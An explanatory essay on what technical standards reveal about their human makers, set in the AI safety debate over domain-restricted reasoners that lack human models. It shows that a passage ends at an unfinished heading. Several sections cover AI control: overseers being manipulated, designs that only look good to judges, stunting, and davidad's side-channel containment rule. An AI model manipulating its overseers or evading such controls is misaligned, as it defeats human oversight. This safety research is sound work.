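# What technical standards reveal about the humans who made them

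## What a technical standard records about its makers

A technical standard is a technical choice that many people share, whether a committee or custom fixed it. Examples include decimal notation, the order of the letters on a keyboard, the rate at which a recorder measures a sound wave, and the red, green and blue values that describe a colour on a screen. Some features of these standards follow from mathematics or physics and would suit any maker, while others suit humans in particular or reflect what a few people happened to decide long ago. The difference matters in practice for AI safety, because some researchers hope to build powerful systems that work on technical problems and know nothing about people.

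### The causes behind a sheet of paper

A4, the ordinary office sheet almost everywhere outside North America, measures 210 by 297 millimetres. Cutting it in half across the long side gives two sheets of the same shape. If a sheet has long side L and short side S, each half has sides S and L/2. For the shape to stay the same, L/S must equal S/(L/2), which gives L² = 2S², so the long side must be √2 (about 1.414) times the short one. No other ratio works, so any makers who wanted to halve their pages and keep the shape would arrive at it, whatever their bodies were like. Markus Kuhn, in his online account of the international paper sizes, explains that this is convenient for copying because two A4 pages side by side make an A3 page, which a copier set to 71 per cent (roughly the square root of one half) shrinks onto a single A4 sheet with no wasted margin.

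Humans arrived at the proportions of A4 paper more than once. The physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg set out their advantages in a letter of 1786, and a French tax law of 1798 defined several sheets that match modern sizes exactly. The French series was soon forgotten. According to Kuhn, the engineer Walter Porstmann independently reinvented the whole scheme in Germany more than a century later.

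The ratio determines a sheet's shape but not its size. *Happy birthday, A4!* (2022), from the German standards institute DIN, recounts that Porstmann started from a sheet of one square metre, A0, and halved it repeatedly to get the smaller sizes; four halvings give A4. DIN published the series in August 1922, and it became an international standard in 1975. The use of the metre was a matter of history, not mathematics, and a country with a different unit of length could have applied the same reasoning and ended with a different sheet. History explains more of the American "Letter" sheet, which measures 216 by 279 millimetres. Letter is a quarter of a 17-by-22-inch sheet that a committee of printing-industry representatives recommended in the 1920s. Kuhn calls the reasons for that size obscure, but one hypothesis traces it to a common size of mould for hand-made paper. Successive American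 sizes also differ in shape, with the ratio alternating between about 1.29 and 1.55.

Human bodies and senses help explain why offices settled on A4, the fourth halving, a choice that √2 and the metre don't explain. A1, the first halving, is the size of a poster, and A8, the eighth, is roughly the size of a playing card. Legge and Bigelow (2011), in *Does print size matter for reading?*, compared the print in newspapers, novels and old typefounders' specimens with the range of sizes that people can read at full speed. That range, measured by x-height (the height of a lowercase x), runs from about 0.2 to 2 degrees of visual angle, or 1.4 to 14 millimetres at a reading distance of 40 centimetres. They concluded that economics, technology and taste all influence type, but that human vision plays the dominant part in limiting the sizes in common use. Twelve-point Times New Roman has an x-height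 of about 1.9 millimetres, and its average letter is roughly as wide as the x is high. About 110 such letters would fit edge to edge across a sheet of A4, but only 27 would fit across A8, so a business letter on A8 would be tiresome to read.

Bodies have shaped units of length more directly. In *Body-based units of measure in cultural evolution*, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) documented units taken from the body in 186 cultures and noted that many early standardised systems grew out of such units, such as the cubit and the fathom (the distance between the fingertips of outstretched arms). People kept using these units for centuries after official ones arrived, partly because things made with them fit their users. The University of Helsinki's summary of the study, *Body-based units of measure are surprisingly diverse and fit for purpose*, gives the example of Khanty, Karelian and Sámi skis,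 which their makers measured by their own height or fathom.

Standards for lossy compression record the most about human senses. Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail that the designers expect people not to notice, though a creature with different senses might find the loss obvious. Unlike a lossless format, a lossy one doesn't let a computer rebuild every original measurement of a photograph or recording. The encoder typically splits the signal into components, such as broad and fine patterns in a picture, and stores each with only as much precision as people are likely to notice. The rule that sets those precisions is therefore a rough description of human sight or hearing, although limits on storage and computing power also shape it.

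A standard may thus owe its form to physics or mathematics, to bodies and senses, or to history, and usually to some mixture. The human traits it reveals also vary in how much they would surprise an outsider. A predictable trait is one that a reasoner could derive from physics and general evolutionary theory without ever observing life on Earth. For example, any eye of finite size can resolve only so much detail, so we should expect any makers who read by sight to have a smallest legible letter. A contingent trait depends on the particular history of a lineage or a culture and could have been different. The number of fingers on a human hand is the usual candidate, though it can take some argument to settle whether a trait is really contingent. The use of the metre is a cultural example.

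### Why anyone would want a system without human models

A domain-restricted reasoner is an AI system designed to receive data from a technical field and none about humans. Its designers hope it will lack a human model, meaning an internal representation of how people think, perceive or choose. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons for wanting this.

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design a city's transit network and judge the design by inspecting it. If the system has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because it is good or because it suits the judges, and the judges have no independent way to tell which. If the system knows about transit but little about judges, a design that looks good is better evidence of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a pupil's score is better evidence of what they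 know if they studied the subject than if they studied past papers. They call the desired property an independent audit. Leaving models of humans out of the system does not fully secure it, because engineers who reject bad designs and debug the system still select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the one that arises when the system models people.

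Their other main reason is that ordinary programming errors could do more harm in a system that models people. If a bug reversed the sign of the system's objective, so that it minimised what it should maximise, the result would be much safer for an objective about abstract puzzles than for one about human preferences. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system manipulate its overseers by anticipating their mistakes and reactions. And if a system accurately encodes human values and is built to promote them, outsiders have something to threaten. More speculatively, Kumar and Garrabrant worry that detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer, or might contain unintended goal-seeking subsystems, although they think human models raise this last risk only slightly.

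They do not present these arguments as decisive. It is hard to see how a system that proves theorems superbly would, by itself, bring about a future people want. They also concede that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the humans who set them.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a design along these lines called "STEM AI", after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. The hope is that such a model would be far less able to trick people than one with a detailed picture of human behaviour. Inspection may also be easier, because it looks simpler to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people than to distinguish honest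 reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning.

The proposal has known weaknesses. A model that considers only technical matters might still build another model that also considers other things. And a system whose safety depends on its ignorance of humans cannot help align AI systems with human wishes, even if it helps with protein folding or curing disease.

Others advocate narrow training for a different reason. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends specialised models for fields such as engineering and medicine because of their reliability. Its example is a structural analysis model that learns from validated physics simulations. The model cannot handle questions outside its field, which the paper considers an advantage because it reduces the risk of confident wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. Such a model might also lack a model of humans, but only as a side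 effect.

### Levels of access

How much a domain-restricted reasoner could learn from a standard depends on how much of the standard it can access. At the lowest level, it has only the standard's values. For A4 paper, these are two numbers, 210 and 297, with no indication of what they measure. Even these contain some information, since their ratio is √2 to within one part in ten thousand. At the next level, it has data stored in the format, which for A4 would be printed or written pages. Their margins, line lengths and letter sizes show how the makers used the sheet, and the lettering also gives some evidence about their eyesight. At the highest level, it has the documentation. DIN's short anniversary text mentions desk drawers, postcards, advertising columns and the German State Railway, so a reader who had never heard of humans would learn about much more than paper size.

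Scientific corpora usually contain all of these together. An article on enzyme chemistry gives measurements in decimal notation, shows results in compressed colour images, and explains in the methods section why the experimenters chose a particular instrument or setting. A designer who wants to supply only bare values has to remove the rest.

### Odds, bits and what data cannot settle

Claims about what a reasoner "could work out" stay vague until someone says how strongly the evidence counts. The standard tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

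posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the reasoner sees the data. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the reasoner sees the data.

In an invented example, a reasoner learns that an unknown people built a doorway two metres high, and it wonders how tall they were. It compares the hypothesis that adults stood between 1.5 and 1.9 metres with the hypothesis that they stood under one metre. Small animals are more common than large ones, so it starts by thinking short makers four times as likely as tall ones. The prior odds for tall makers are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose tall makers would build a doorway of about this height 32 per cent of the time, and short makers, perhaps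 for grandeur or to carry furniture through, only 2 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.32/0.02, or 16. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 16 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, so the probability that the makers were tall rises to 80 per cent.

It is often easier to count evidence in bits, because bits can be added where likelihood ratios must be multiplied. One bit is a likelihood ratio of two to one, and n bits are a ratio of 2ⁿ to one, so the doorway's ratio of 16 to one is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The reasoner began 2 bits against the tall makers, gained 4, and ended 2 bits in their favour. If it then finds a stair rail at a height four times as probable under the tall hypothesis, it gains 2 more bits and reaches odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

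The rail counts as separate evidence only if its builder worked from the body and did not simply scale the rail to the door. A second doorway from the same building code adds almost no evidence. Real standards constantly raise this problem. DIN points out that the A-series also determines the dimensions of folders, filing trays, cupboard compartments and printing presses. A reasoner that counted each of these as new evidence about human arms and eyes would become far too confident.

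Another limit remains however much data we have. Suppose the height of a door equals the height of a tall adult plus the clearance the makers liked to leave overhead. A two-metre door could then come from makers 1.8 metres tall who left 20 centimetres, or from makers 1.6 metres tall who left 40. Both pairs predict the same doors, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and measuring more doors adds zero bits of evidence for either. A trait is identifiable if unlimited data would distinguish it from all its rivals, so the makers' height is not identifiable from doors alone.

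The doors are still evidence of their makers' height. If the makers walked through upright, they were no taller than two metres, and if builders seldom leave more than 80 centimetres overhead, they were probably no shorter than 1.2 metres. A reasoner that had considered any height from 0.2 to 3.4 metres possible has narrowed the range to a quarter of its former width, though it still doesn't know the exact height.

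To work out the makers' height from the doorway, the reasoner needs other data that separates height from the unknown clearance. A collection of skis, each cut to its owner's height, would be enough if the reasoner knew the rule the makers used to cut them. So would a written instruction to builders to leave 20 centimetres above the tallest adult. Whether the doorway settles a trait can therefore depend on what else the reasoner has access to.

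Real standards are messier than doorways, and the reasoner isn't given a list of hypotheses with probabilities attached. What could a reasoner with technical data but no description of humans learn from those standards about human anatomy, perception and history? Would any of it be a trait that evolutionary theory could not have predicted?

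## Two views of how much sparse data gives away

Most of the existing argument is about the more general question of how much a very capable reasoner could infer about the world from a small amount of data. Optimists about inference, many of whom find the prospect alarming, think a small sample can reveal a great deal, including facts about whoever produced it. Sceptics answer that a small sample fits too many explanations, and that a reader needs context to choose among them.

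### A message from the stars

The best-known case for optimism about how much sparse data reveals is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and physicists of Einstein's ability are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People find a pattern in whether each star brightens or dims, but none in which stars change, so they record the sequence of brightening and dimming as a string of bits.

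The string falls into groups of 32 bits, each made of four groups of eight, and after 16,384 bits it starts to repeat approximately. That suggests a grid with rows 512 groups long. When the stars stop flickering after about a month and a half, the grid has 256 rows and contains 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256), or roughly half a megabyte.

In this grid, points resemble their neighbours to the left and right more than those above and below. An ordinary picture should show no such difference, which counts against an early guess about the senders' bodies. People suppose that the senders have four types of colour receptor, where most humans have three, because the grid looks like a picture and the four numbers at each point look like four colours.

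Years later two theories survive. One is that the grid is a projection, like a shadow, of objects in a five-dimensional space where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit data already seen, researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the remaining 224. A second grid arrives after ten years. It fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid adds information about acceleration, and by the fifth the physicists can predict almost everything they receive.

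The senders themselves appear only after millennia of frames, when some of the objects use tentacles to move other objects and make signs, apparently to teach the word "rock". The humans conclude that the senders are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists then argue that the senders reproduce asexually and occasionally exchange genetic material and brain content, because this seems the most likely way such slow creatures could have built a technological civilisation. From there the humans work out enough of the senders' psychology to persuade them to grant internet access.

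The story does depict a reasoner recovering contingent traits, since an outsider could hardly have derived asexual reproduction with exchanges of brain content from general evolutionary theory alone. But the reasoner recovers them from thousands of years of footage of the senders' behaviour, in a message the senders made to be understood, and not from a format. The one inference from the layout of the data to the senders' anatomy, the four colour receptors, led to nothing. Since Yudkowsky invented both the message and the successful decoding, the story can illustrate his view but can't be evidence for it.

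In the middle of the story, Yudkowsky turns to real reasoners and claims that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) connected to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. He means only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under active consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, which is a weaker claim than people often remember. His reason is that mathematicians often invent structures before anyone needs them, as Riemann did with the curved geometries that Einstein later used.

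Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce from finite data. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit outright and that those predicting a 1 have a combined probability of p. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates hypotheses worth 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates hypotheses worth p. The expected loss is

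p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. At that rate, n bits could single out one hypothesis from 2ⁿ equally likely ones, and for a single grid in the story n is more than four million. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people hear that a quantity is bounded and assume that the bound is modest.

He adds that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with across the worlds the reasoner considers probable. (This holds only if "correlated" covers any statistical dependence.) The correlation requirement matters a great deal for standards. The √2 ratio of A4 paper, for example, would suit makers with any kind of eye, so even a perfect reasoner could learn nothing about their eyes from it.

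### Narrow data in AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar worry about AI systems with restricted data. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he discusses "stunting", or limiting a system's abilities so that people can control it. According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, developers face a dilemma because a system they stunt too much is just another piece of dumb software, and one they stunt too little may overcome its handicaps.

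One form of stunting would give the system only facts about a single narrow field, such as the chemistry of peptides (short chains of amino acids). Bostrom doubts this would be reliable, because a much more intelligent system could infer more from the data than its owners expect, and the data may bear on other fields in ways nobody has noticed. The system might also reach some conclusions by reasoning without any data. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, lists Yudkowsky's story as related fiction.

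Peptide data could carry information about people because chemists don't study peptides at random. A database with unusually detailed entries for a few hormones would reflect somebody's medical interests. But a reasoner would still have to distinguish medical interest from other causes, such as ease of synthesis. Bostrom's argument establishes only that a leak is possible, not how large it would be.

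Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* makes the point for tasks as well as data. It is hard even to specify the problem of designing a mass transit system without modelling the humans who will ride in it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that abstract puzzles also reveal a little about their designers, and the puzzles reveal more if the designers tuned them to stand in for problems that people care about. They treat this as a matter of degree and want the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences to be low, so that learning one reduces uncertainty about the other only a little. They think, for example, that an AI system is much less likely to develop human models if it trains in a virtual environment generated by a program than if it trains on human text and video.

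### What a falling apple leaves open

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal answered Yudkowsky in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The essay interprets the webcam claim in a strong sense, in which a superintelligence would consider Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames of the apple, and would give general relativity a decent chance after one frame of an apple and one of grass. On a weaker reading, the system would merely think of the equations, which it could do without the pictures, just as a monkey at a typewriter could produce them by chance.

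titotal concedes a good deal. The essay assumes that the system has already found out how to turn the file into a picture, and accepts that the first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, some vanish on one side, and others appear on the opposite side. That could be enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. Three frames would allow a guess at acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds little to the first twenty. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than a poor one.

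Gravity is much harder to recover than motion. In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another with a force that grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance. Between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, this force is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. A video of the two apples falling side by side seems to count against the theory, since both accelerate downwards at the same rate and neither visibly approaches the other.

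Simpler explanations also fit the video. The camera could be aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything above it, or objects might naturally accelerate unless something stops them. A Newtonian explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. Even then, the system could not tell whether the force falls with the square or the cube of the distance, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes. The classic evidence for general relativity over Newton came from the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun, neither of which appears in the video.

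The grass presents the same problem as the doorway whose height depended on both the makers' stature and the clearance they liked. How far a blade bends under its own weight depends on its weight relative to its stiffness. If gravity and stiffness both doubled, the blade would take exactly the same curve. titotal notes that the system would have no information about the grass's density or what holds it upright, so the strength of gravity could not be worked out from the picture.

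At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that both illustrations are computer graphics. The software that made them included neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so a system that deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world that produced its data.

This counts heavily against the strong reading of the webcam claim, but less heavily against the idea that standards reveal their makers. titotal argues more generally that observations must be fit for purpose. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the laboratory by building a delicate balance, enclosing it against draughts, and using a lead ball of about 160 kilograms. Filming a falling apple does not make that measurement. But the designers of a lossy compression format perform experiments on human eyes and ears, or rely on other people's, and write the results into the standard. A reasoner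 that receives such a format has something closer to Cavendish's readings than to a video of a falling apple, although it isn't told what was measured.

### Files without labels

Labels matter because titotal is generous in assuming that the system can already see the picture. A computer file is only a series of numbers, usually bytes with values from 0 to 255. A file of 86,400 bytes, for example, could hold one temperature reading for each second of a day, or 43,200 two-byte readings taken every two seconds. It could also be a colour image 160 points wide and 180 high, with three bytes per point (160 × 180 × 3 = 86,400).

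Optimists have a good answer for simple files. In most images nearby points are similar, so a reasoner can try different row lengths and see which one makes the rows line up. It can find the number of colour values at each point similarly, by checking whether numbers three apart are more alike than numbers four apart. It can do both without being told what an image is, just by looking for the arrangement that makes the numbers easiest to predict.

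But the structure doesn't settle what the data means. A reasoner might establish that the file holds one slowly varying quantity per second and still not know whether it is a temperature or a pressure. Even if it knew the quantity was temperature, the values could be in degrees Celsius, degrees Fahrenheit or the raw units of a sensor whose calibration is recorded elsewhere. In colour data, the three numbers at each point may be recognisable as three channels, but the numbers alone don't specify which wavelengths of light each channel represents.

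Compression makes even the structure hard to find, because a compressed image no longer stores its pixels one after another. Strong encryption hides the structure completely from anyone without the key. Engineers who decode unfamiliar formats usually run experiments. They photograph a plain white wall, or change one setting in the program that writes the file, and see which bytes change. A reasoner with a fixed archive can't do this, but having many files in one format may help. A header that gives the length of what follows, for example, is easier to spot across a hundred files than in one. If all hundred used the same unknown unit, though, the extra files wouldn't help identify it.

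Computing time is a further obstacle, which the theoretical limit on inference leaves out. There are 2⁵¹² programs of just 64 bytes, about 10¹⁵⁴, and no physical computer could try them all. Optimists reply that a clever reasoner would not need to search blindly, because it would start from ideas natural in mathematics, such as grids and projections. That is plausible for images, but it is less clear what would lead a reasoner with no knowledge of animals to the idea of a nervous system with odd gaps in its hearing. The disagreement has since led to contests in decoding unlabelled files.

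### Messages without shared context

For decades, scholars who think about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have faced the similar problem of whether anyone could read a signal if one arrived. Several contributors to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) approach the question through ancient scripts. Some SETI enthusiasts had pointed out that medieval Europeans learned from the ancient Greeks through one-way messages from the distant past. In their chapter, Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley argue that this task was trivial compared with deciphering a message from another world, because Arab scholars had already studied and translated the Greek texts, and everyone involved was human.

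The anthropologist Kathryn Denning is sceptical about decipherment. The Space Review's review of the book quotes her on the common assumption that older and more advanced senders would kindly make their messages comprehensible. In *Universal Translator Might be Needed to Understand ET*, a Space.com article, she considers what happens when the other party cannot answer questions or respond to misreadings. Readers then have to correct themselves, and with centuries between exchanges an early mistake could last a long time. Ancient Origins' *NASA Book Argues Archaeology Can Help Decode Alien Signals* also reports her warning that measuring a signal's complexity does not reveal its meaning.

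The decipherment of Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, supports her concern about context. Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 without a bilingual inscription, partly by noticing patterns in how the signs combined, which is the kind of work an optimist would expect to succeed. But he also guessed that certain groups of signs were the names of Cretan towns, and the script turned out to record an early form of Greek, a language scholars already knew. A reasoner that knew no Greek and no geography could have found the same patterns without getting any further.

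Centauri Dreams' *Communicating With Aliens* (2021) argues that people understand each other because their similar bodies and experiences let them build a shared vocabulary, and that an alien or artificial species might have neither in common with us. The article also gives a reason for optimism, since any species able to design an interstellar link must understand information theory. Similarly, a domain-restricted reasoner would share mathematics and engineering with the designers of a compression format, but not their sense of hearing.

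Reading a message and inferring a trait are different tasks, though. An archaeologist who can't read the inscription on a knife may still learn from the handle roughly how large its owner's hand was. Denning's objections apply fully to the meaning of symbols, which may be arbitrary, but less to features of an object that have to fit a body. How much a number in a standard reveals about its makers therefore depends largely on whether it has to fit a human, as a handle does, or is only a label they agreed on.

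### Megabytes against short laws

The optimists' most quantitative reply to the sceptics is to compare the length of a theory with the amount of data. Yudkowsky measures real reasoners against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. No machine could carry out the method in full, but it gives a standard for what the data support.

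Suppose that a program containing the basic laws of physics takes a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, which is an optimistic guess. Its starting weight would be tiny, around 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. An uncompressed colour image 1,280 points wide and 720 high holds about 2.8 million bytes, or 22 million bits. If the laws allowed the program to describe that single image with even 10,000 fewer bits than a program without them, the saving would outweigh the 8,000 bits needed to state them.

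However, a program that produces the image must also specify the apple, the lighting, the camera and how the camera turns light into numbers, which together may take far more bits than the laws. More importantly, only the bits on which two hypotheses disagree can help us choose between them, regardless of the file's size. If a constant downward force and the attraction of an unseen planet predict the same pixels, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and 22 million bits contain no evidence for one over the other. The shorter force law then keeps whatever advantage in probability it had before we saw the image.

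The sceptics' case is even stronger for standards, because a bare value contains much less data than an image. The sides of A4 paper, for example, are 210 and 297 millimetres. Any whole number below 512 can be written in nine bits, so the two numbers together take 18. A program could save up to nine of those bits by calculating the longer side from the shorter with √2, if the rule were short enough to state. A description of creatures with hands, eyes and desks would take far more than 18 bits, so the shortest explanation of the numbers leaves out the makers.

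Optimists can respond that a reasoner needs to describe the makers only once, however many standards that description helps explain. If the description takes 1,000 bits and shortens the account of each standard by 10, positing makers becomes worthwhile after a hundred standards, provided that these are independent and not, like folders and filing trays, copies of one decision. A reasoner may also already have good reason to believe in makers, perhaps because its data includes circuit diagrams or because it has examined its own construction. It could then start by asking what the makers were like.

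### What passes through a convention

A technical corpus might hold millions of images in one format, but each contains little about its makers. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits how far the number of images can make up for this.

Let T be a trait of the makers, C the convention they adopted and F a file, or any number of files, in that convention. Suppose that the trait affects the files only through the convention, so that once a reasoner knows C, the trait makes no difference to which files it should expect. Write I(T; F) for the mutual information between trait and files, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. (This is an average reduction in uncertainty, not the count of bits in a likelihood ratio.) The information that C and F together carry about T can be split in two ways:

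I(T; C, F) = I(T; C) + I(T; F | C) = I(T; F) + I(T; C | F)

The vertical bar means "given that the reasoner already knows". By assumption the files add nothing about the trait once C is known, so I(T; F | C) is zero. That leaves

I(T; F) = I(T; C) − I(T; C | F).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(T; F) cannot exceed I(T; C). On average, a reasoner can't learn more about the trait from any number of files than from knowing the convention exactly.

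Suppose, in the doorway example, that the makers are equally likely to be tall or short, and that their building code requires either high or low doors. Tall makers choose the high code 90 per cent of the time, and short makers choose it 10 per cent of the time. Knowing the code then removes about 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the makers' height. A survey of doors that misidentifies the code one time in ten removes only about 0.32 bits. Even a perfect survey of a million doors removes only about 0.53 bits, the same as knowing the code.

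The same limit applies to the odds in any single case. Tall makers are nine times as likely as short ones to choose the high code, so no collection of doors built to the code can favour tall makers by more than nine to one. This is because the probability of the doors given tall makers is an average over the two codes, weighted by how likely tall makers are to choose each, and neither weight is more than nine times the corresponding weight for short makers.

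The assumption behind the theorem often fails in practice. If the files contain images of human faces or recordings of speech, the makers' traits reach them through the subject matter as well as the format, and the format's limit no longer applies to the whole file. Removing the human marks from a dataset would require dealing with both routes. C also has to include every choice in the standard that the trait influenced. A format with a table of dozens of numbers, each fitted to human vision, can reveal much more about its makers than a single page size.

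### Where optimists and sceptics part

Optimists can accept that some files won't identify some traits. A corpus contains many kinds of data, they can argue, and one kind will often distinguish possibilities that another can't, as a collection of skis did for the height of the door-makers. Sceptics doubt that the right combination will turn up unless somebody arranges it. Whether it will depends on which conventions the corpus contains and how each varies with the trait, so the dispute can't be settled in general.

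The prior causes a deeper disagreement when data is scarce. The length of a program depends on the programming language. A theorem about Solomonoff's method guarantees only that switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the data. With gigabytes of data that amount hardly matters. With 18 bits it can decide the outcome, since a language with a short built-in command for "animal with two hands" would make human-like makers probable, and a language that needed a very long program to describe them would make them extremely improbable. An optimist who claims that the dimensions of a sheet of paper alone point to its users is therefore also making a claim about the prior.

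Specifying the level of access resolves some of the disagreement. The sceptics have the stronger case when only bare values are available, and the optimists do when documentation is included, because words, numbers and diagrams make one another easier to interpret. Real chemistry data would usually come with all three, so Bostrom's worry about peptide data is most convincing at this level. Data stored in a format but without its documentation is harder to judge, and neither Yudkowsky's story nor titotal's apple closely matches that case.

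How much a file can reveal about a trait also depends on how well theory already predicts that trait. If general evolutionary theory gives the trait a probability of 99 per cent before the reasoner sees any data, only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, and no file can remove more than that on average. A correct guess would then not show that the reasoner had learned anything from the standard. If theory leaves eight possibilities equally likely, a file can provide up to three bits.

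Theory may be unable to predict some traits. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages, and past some point no amount of intelligence can help. If the history of a lineage or a convention is as sensitive to small events, nobody could have forecast how it would turn out. A standard could still, in principle, carry evidence of a trait that evolutionary theory could never have predicted, just as an old diary can record the weather on a particular day. The reasoner would then have no theory to check its reading against, and a mistake like the four colour receptors might go uncorrected until better data arrived.

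## Whether the human marks can be removed

Yudkowsky conceded that even a perfect reasoner can't learn about something from data that doesn't depend on it. In 2022 the AI safety researcher davidad based a method on this. His short post *Side-channels* argues that developers can stop a program from learning about the outside world if they are careful about what they put in. He doesn't expect this to happen by default, and he urges people at AI companies to push for it.

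### davidad's rule

The rule is to give the training process only inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model. Organosilicon compounds join carbon to silicon, and the Bohr model is a 1913 picture of the atom in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. The octopuses stand for any makers whose bodies, history and physical surroundings differ from ours.

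For an input x that obeys the rule,

P(x | human makers) / P(x | octopus makers) = 1.

Such an input is no evidence for either kind of maker. If the computation is also deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result, the trained system depends on its input and on nothing else. The data-processing inequality then applies. Let T be a trait of the makers, X the input and S the trained system:

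I(T; S) ≤ I(T; X) = 0.

davidad puts the point in terms of mathematical functions. Many different universes could contain a computer that calculates the same function, and nothing inside the calculation distinguishes one from another except the inputs. At most, the system could learn that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, and he isn't sure of even that. Information might also enter through side channels, which are unintended physical signals such as variations in how long an operation takes, and he would close these by denying the program clocks, networks and sources of randomness and by using error-correcting memory.

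The guarantee covers only the kinds of maker that were compared. Suppose humans and octopuses are equally likely to supply a file of pictures, while makers who navigate by echo would hardly ever do so. The file passes the test against octopuses, but a reasoner can still infer that its makers can probably see. To hide every trait, an input would have to be equally likely under all the kinds of maker that the reasoner takes seriously. davidad probably intends this broader condition, since he offers the octopuses as an example, but it is much harder to check.

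The rule also doesn't affect what a system can work out without data. It keeps out evidence of contingent traits, but a system can still guess the predictable ones as easily as before.

### Go boards and colliding blocks

davidad's favourite example is self-play in Go, the method of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and saw no human games. The core of Go is simple enough for octopuses to have invented it. Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, and they capture stones by surrounding them.

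The standard board, however, has 19 lines each way. Early Chinese boards had 17, and beginners often play on 9 or 13, so the number isn't mathematically necessary. A larger board makes for a longer game, so its size could depend on the players' patience, memory or lifespan. If patient makers were twice as likely as impatient ones to settle on 19 lines, a 19-line board would be one bit of evidence that its makers were patient. So on a strict reading, the 19-line board fails the rule, but only slightly.

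Go's scoring rules also bear human marks. Under Chinese rules, players count their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround, while under Japanese rules they count the surrounded points and the prisoners. The two methods nearly always agree on the winner, and nonhuman players could use either. Komi, the compensation White receives for moving second, is more revealing. It is usually 7.5 points in China and 6.5 in Japan. Perfect play would determine a fair value, which any makers could in principle discover, but nobody has solved the game on a full-sized board. Professional associations set komi based on how often Black won, and raised it over the years. Komi therefore reflects both the structure of Go and how well humans play it.

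Developers could remove most of these marks by choosing the board size and komi at random for each game. The only mark left would be the limits they set on the random choice. Chess, which AlphaZero also learned, would need far more changes, since castling and the pawn's double first step entered the game in Europe over several centuries.

davidad's other example is a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with semi-rigid objects of random shapes. He accepts that it carries more risk than Go, in exchange for more use in engineering. Its obvious human mark would be the strength of gravity, but a reasoner that sees only numbers, without units, can't read that off directly. It can measure only ratios. Suppose gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, the objects are 10 centimetres long, and the simulator advances in steps of 1/60 of a second, as many video games do to match the refresh rate of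 a screen. The ratio that governs how a fall looks is

(gravity × step²) / length = 9.8 × (1/60)² / 0.1 ≈ 0.027,

and an object released from rest falls half this fraction of its own length, about 1.4 per cent, in the first step. Objects a sixth of the size under the Moon's gravity would fall in the same way. Gravity isn't identifiable from the simulation, for the same reason that titotal's blade of grass couldn't reveal it, and a developer who varied the ratio at random would remove even this trace.

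The subject matter is harder to disguise, because even a simulator with perfectly random shapes can reflect somebody's idea of which physics is worth simulating. People who live on dry land and build with bricks and beams have good reason to simulate hard objects that fall and collide. Engineers who lived in water might have started with soft bodies drifting in a current.

### The dispute over floating-point numbers

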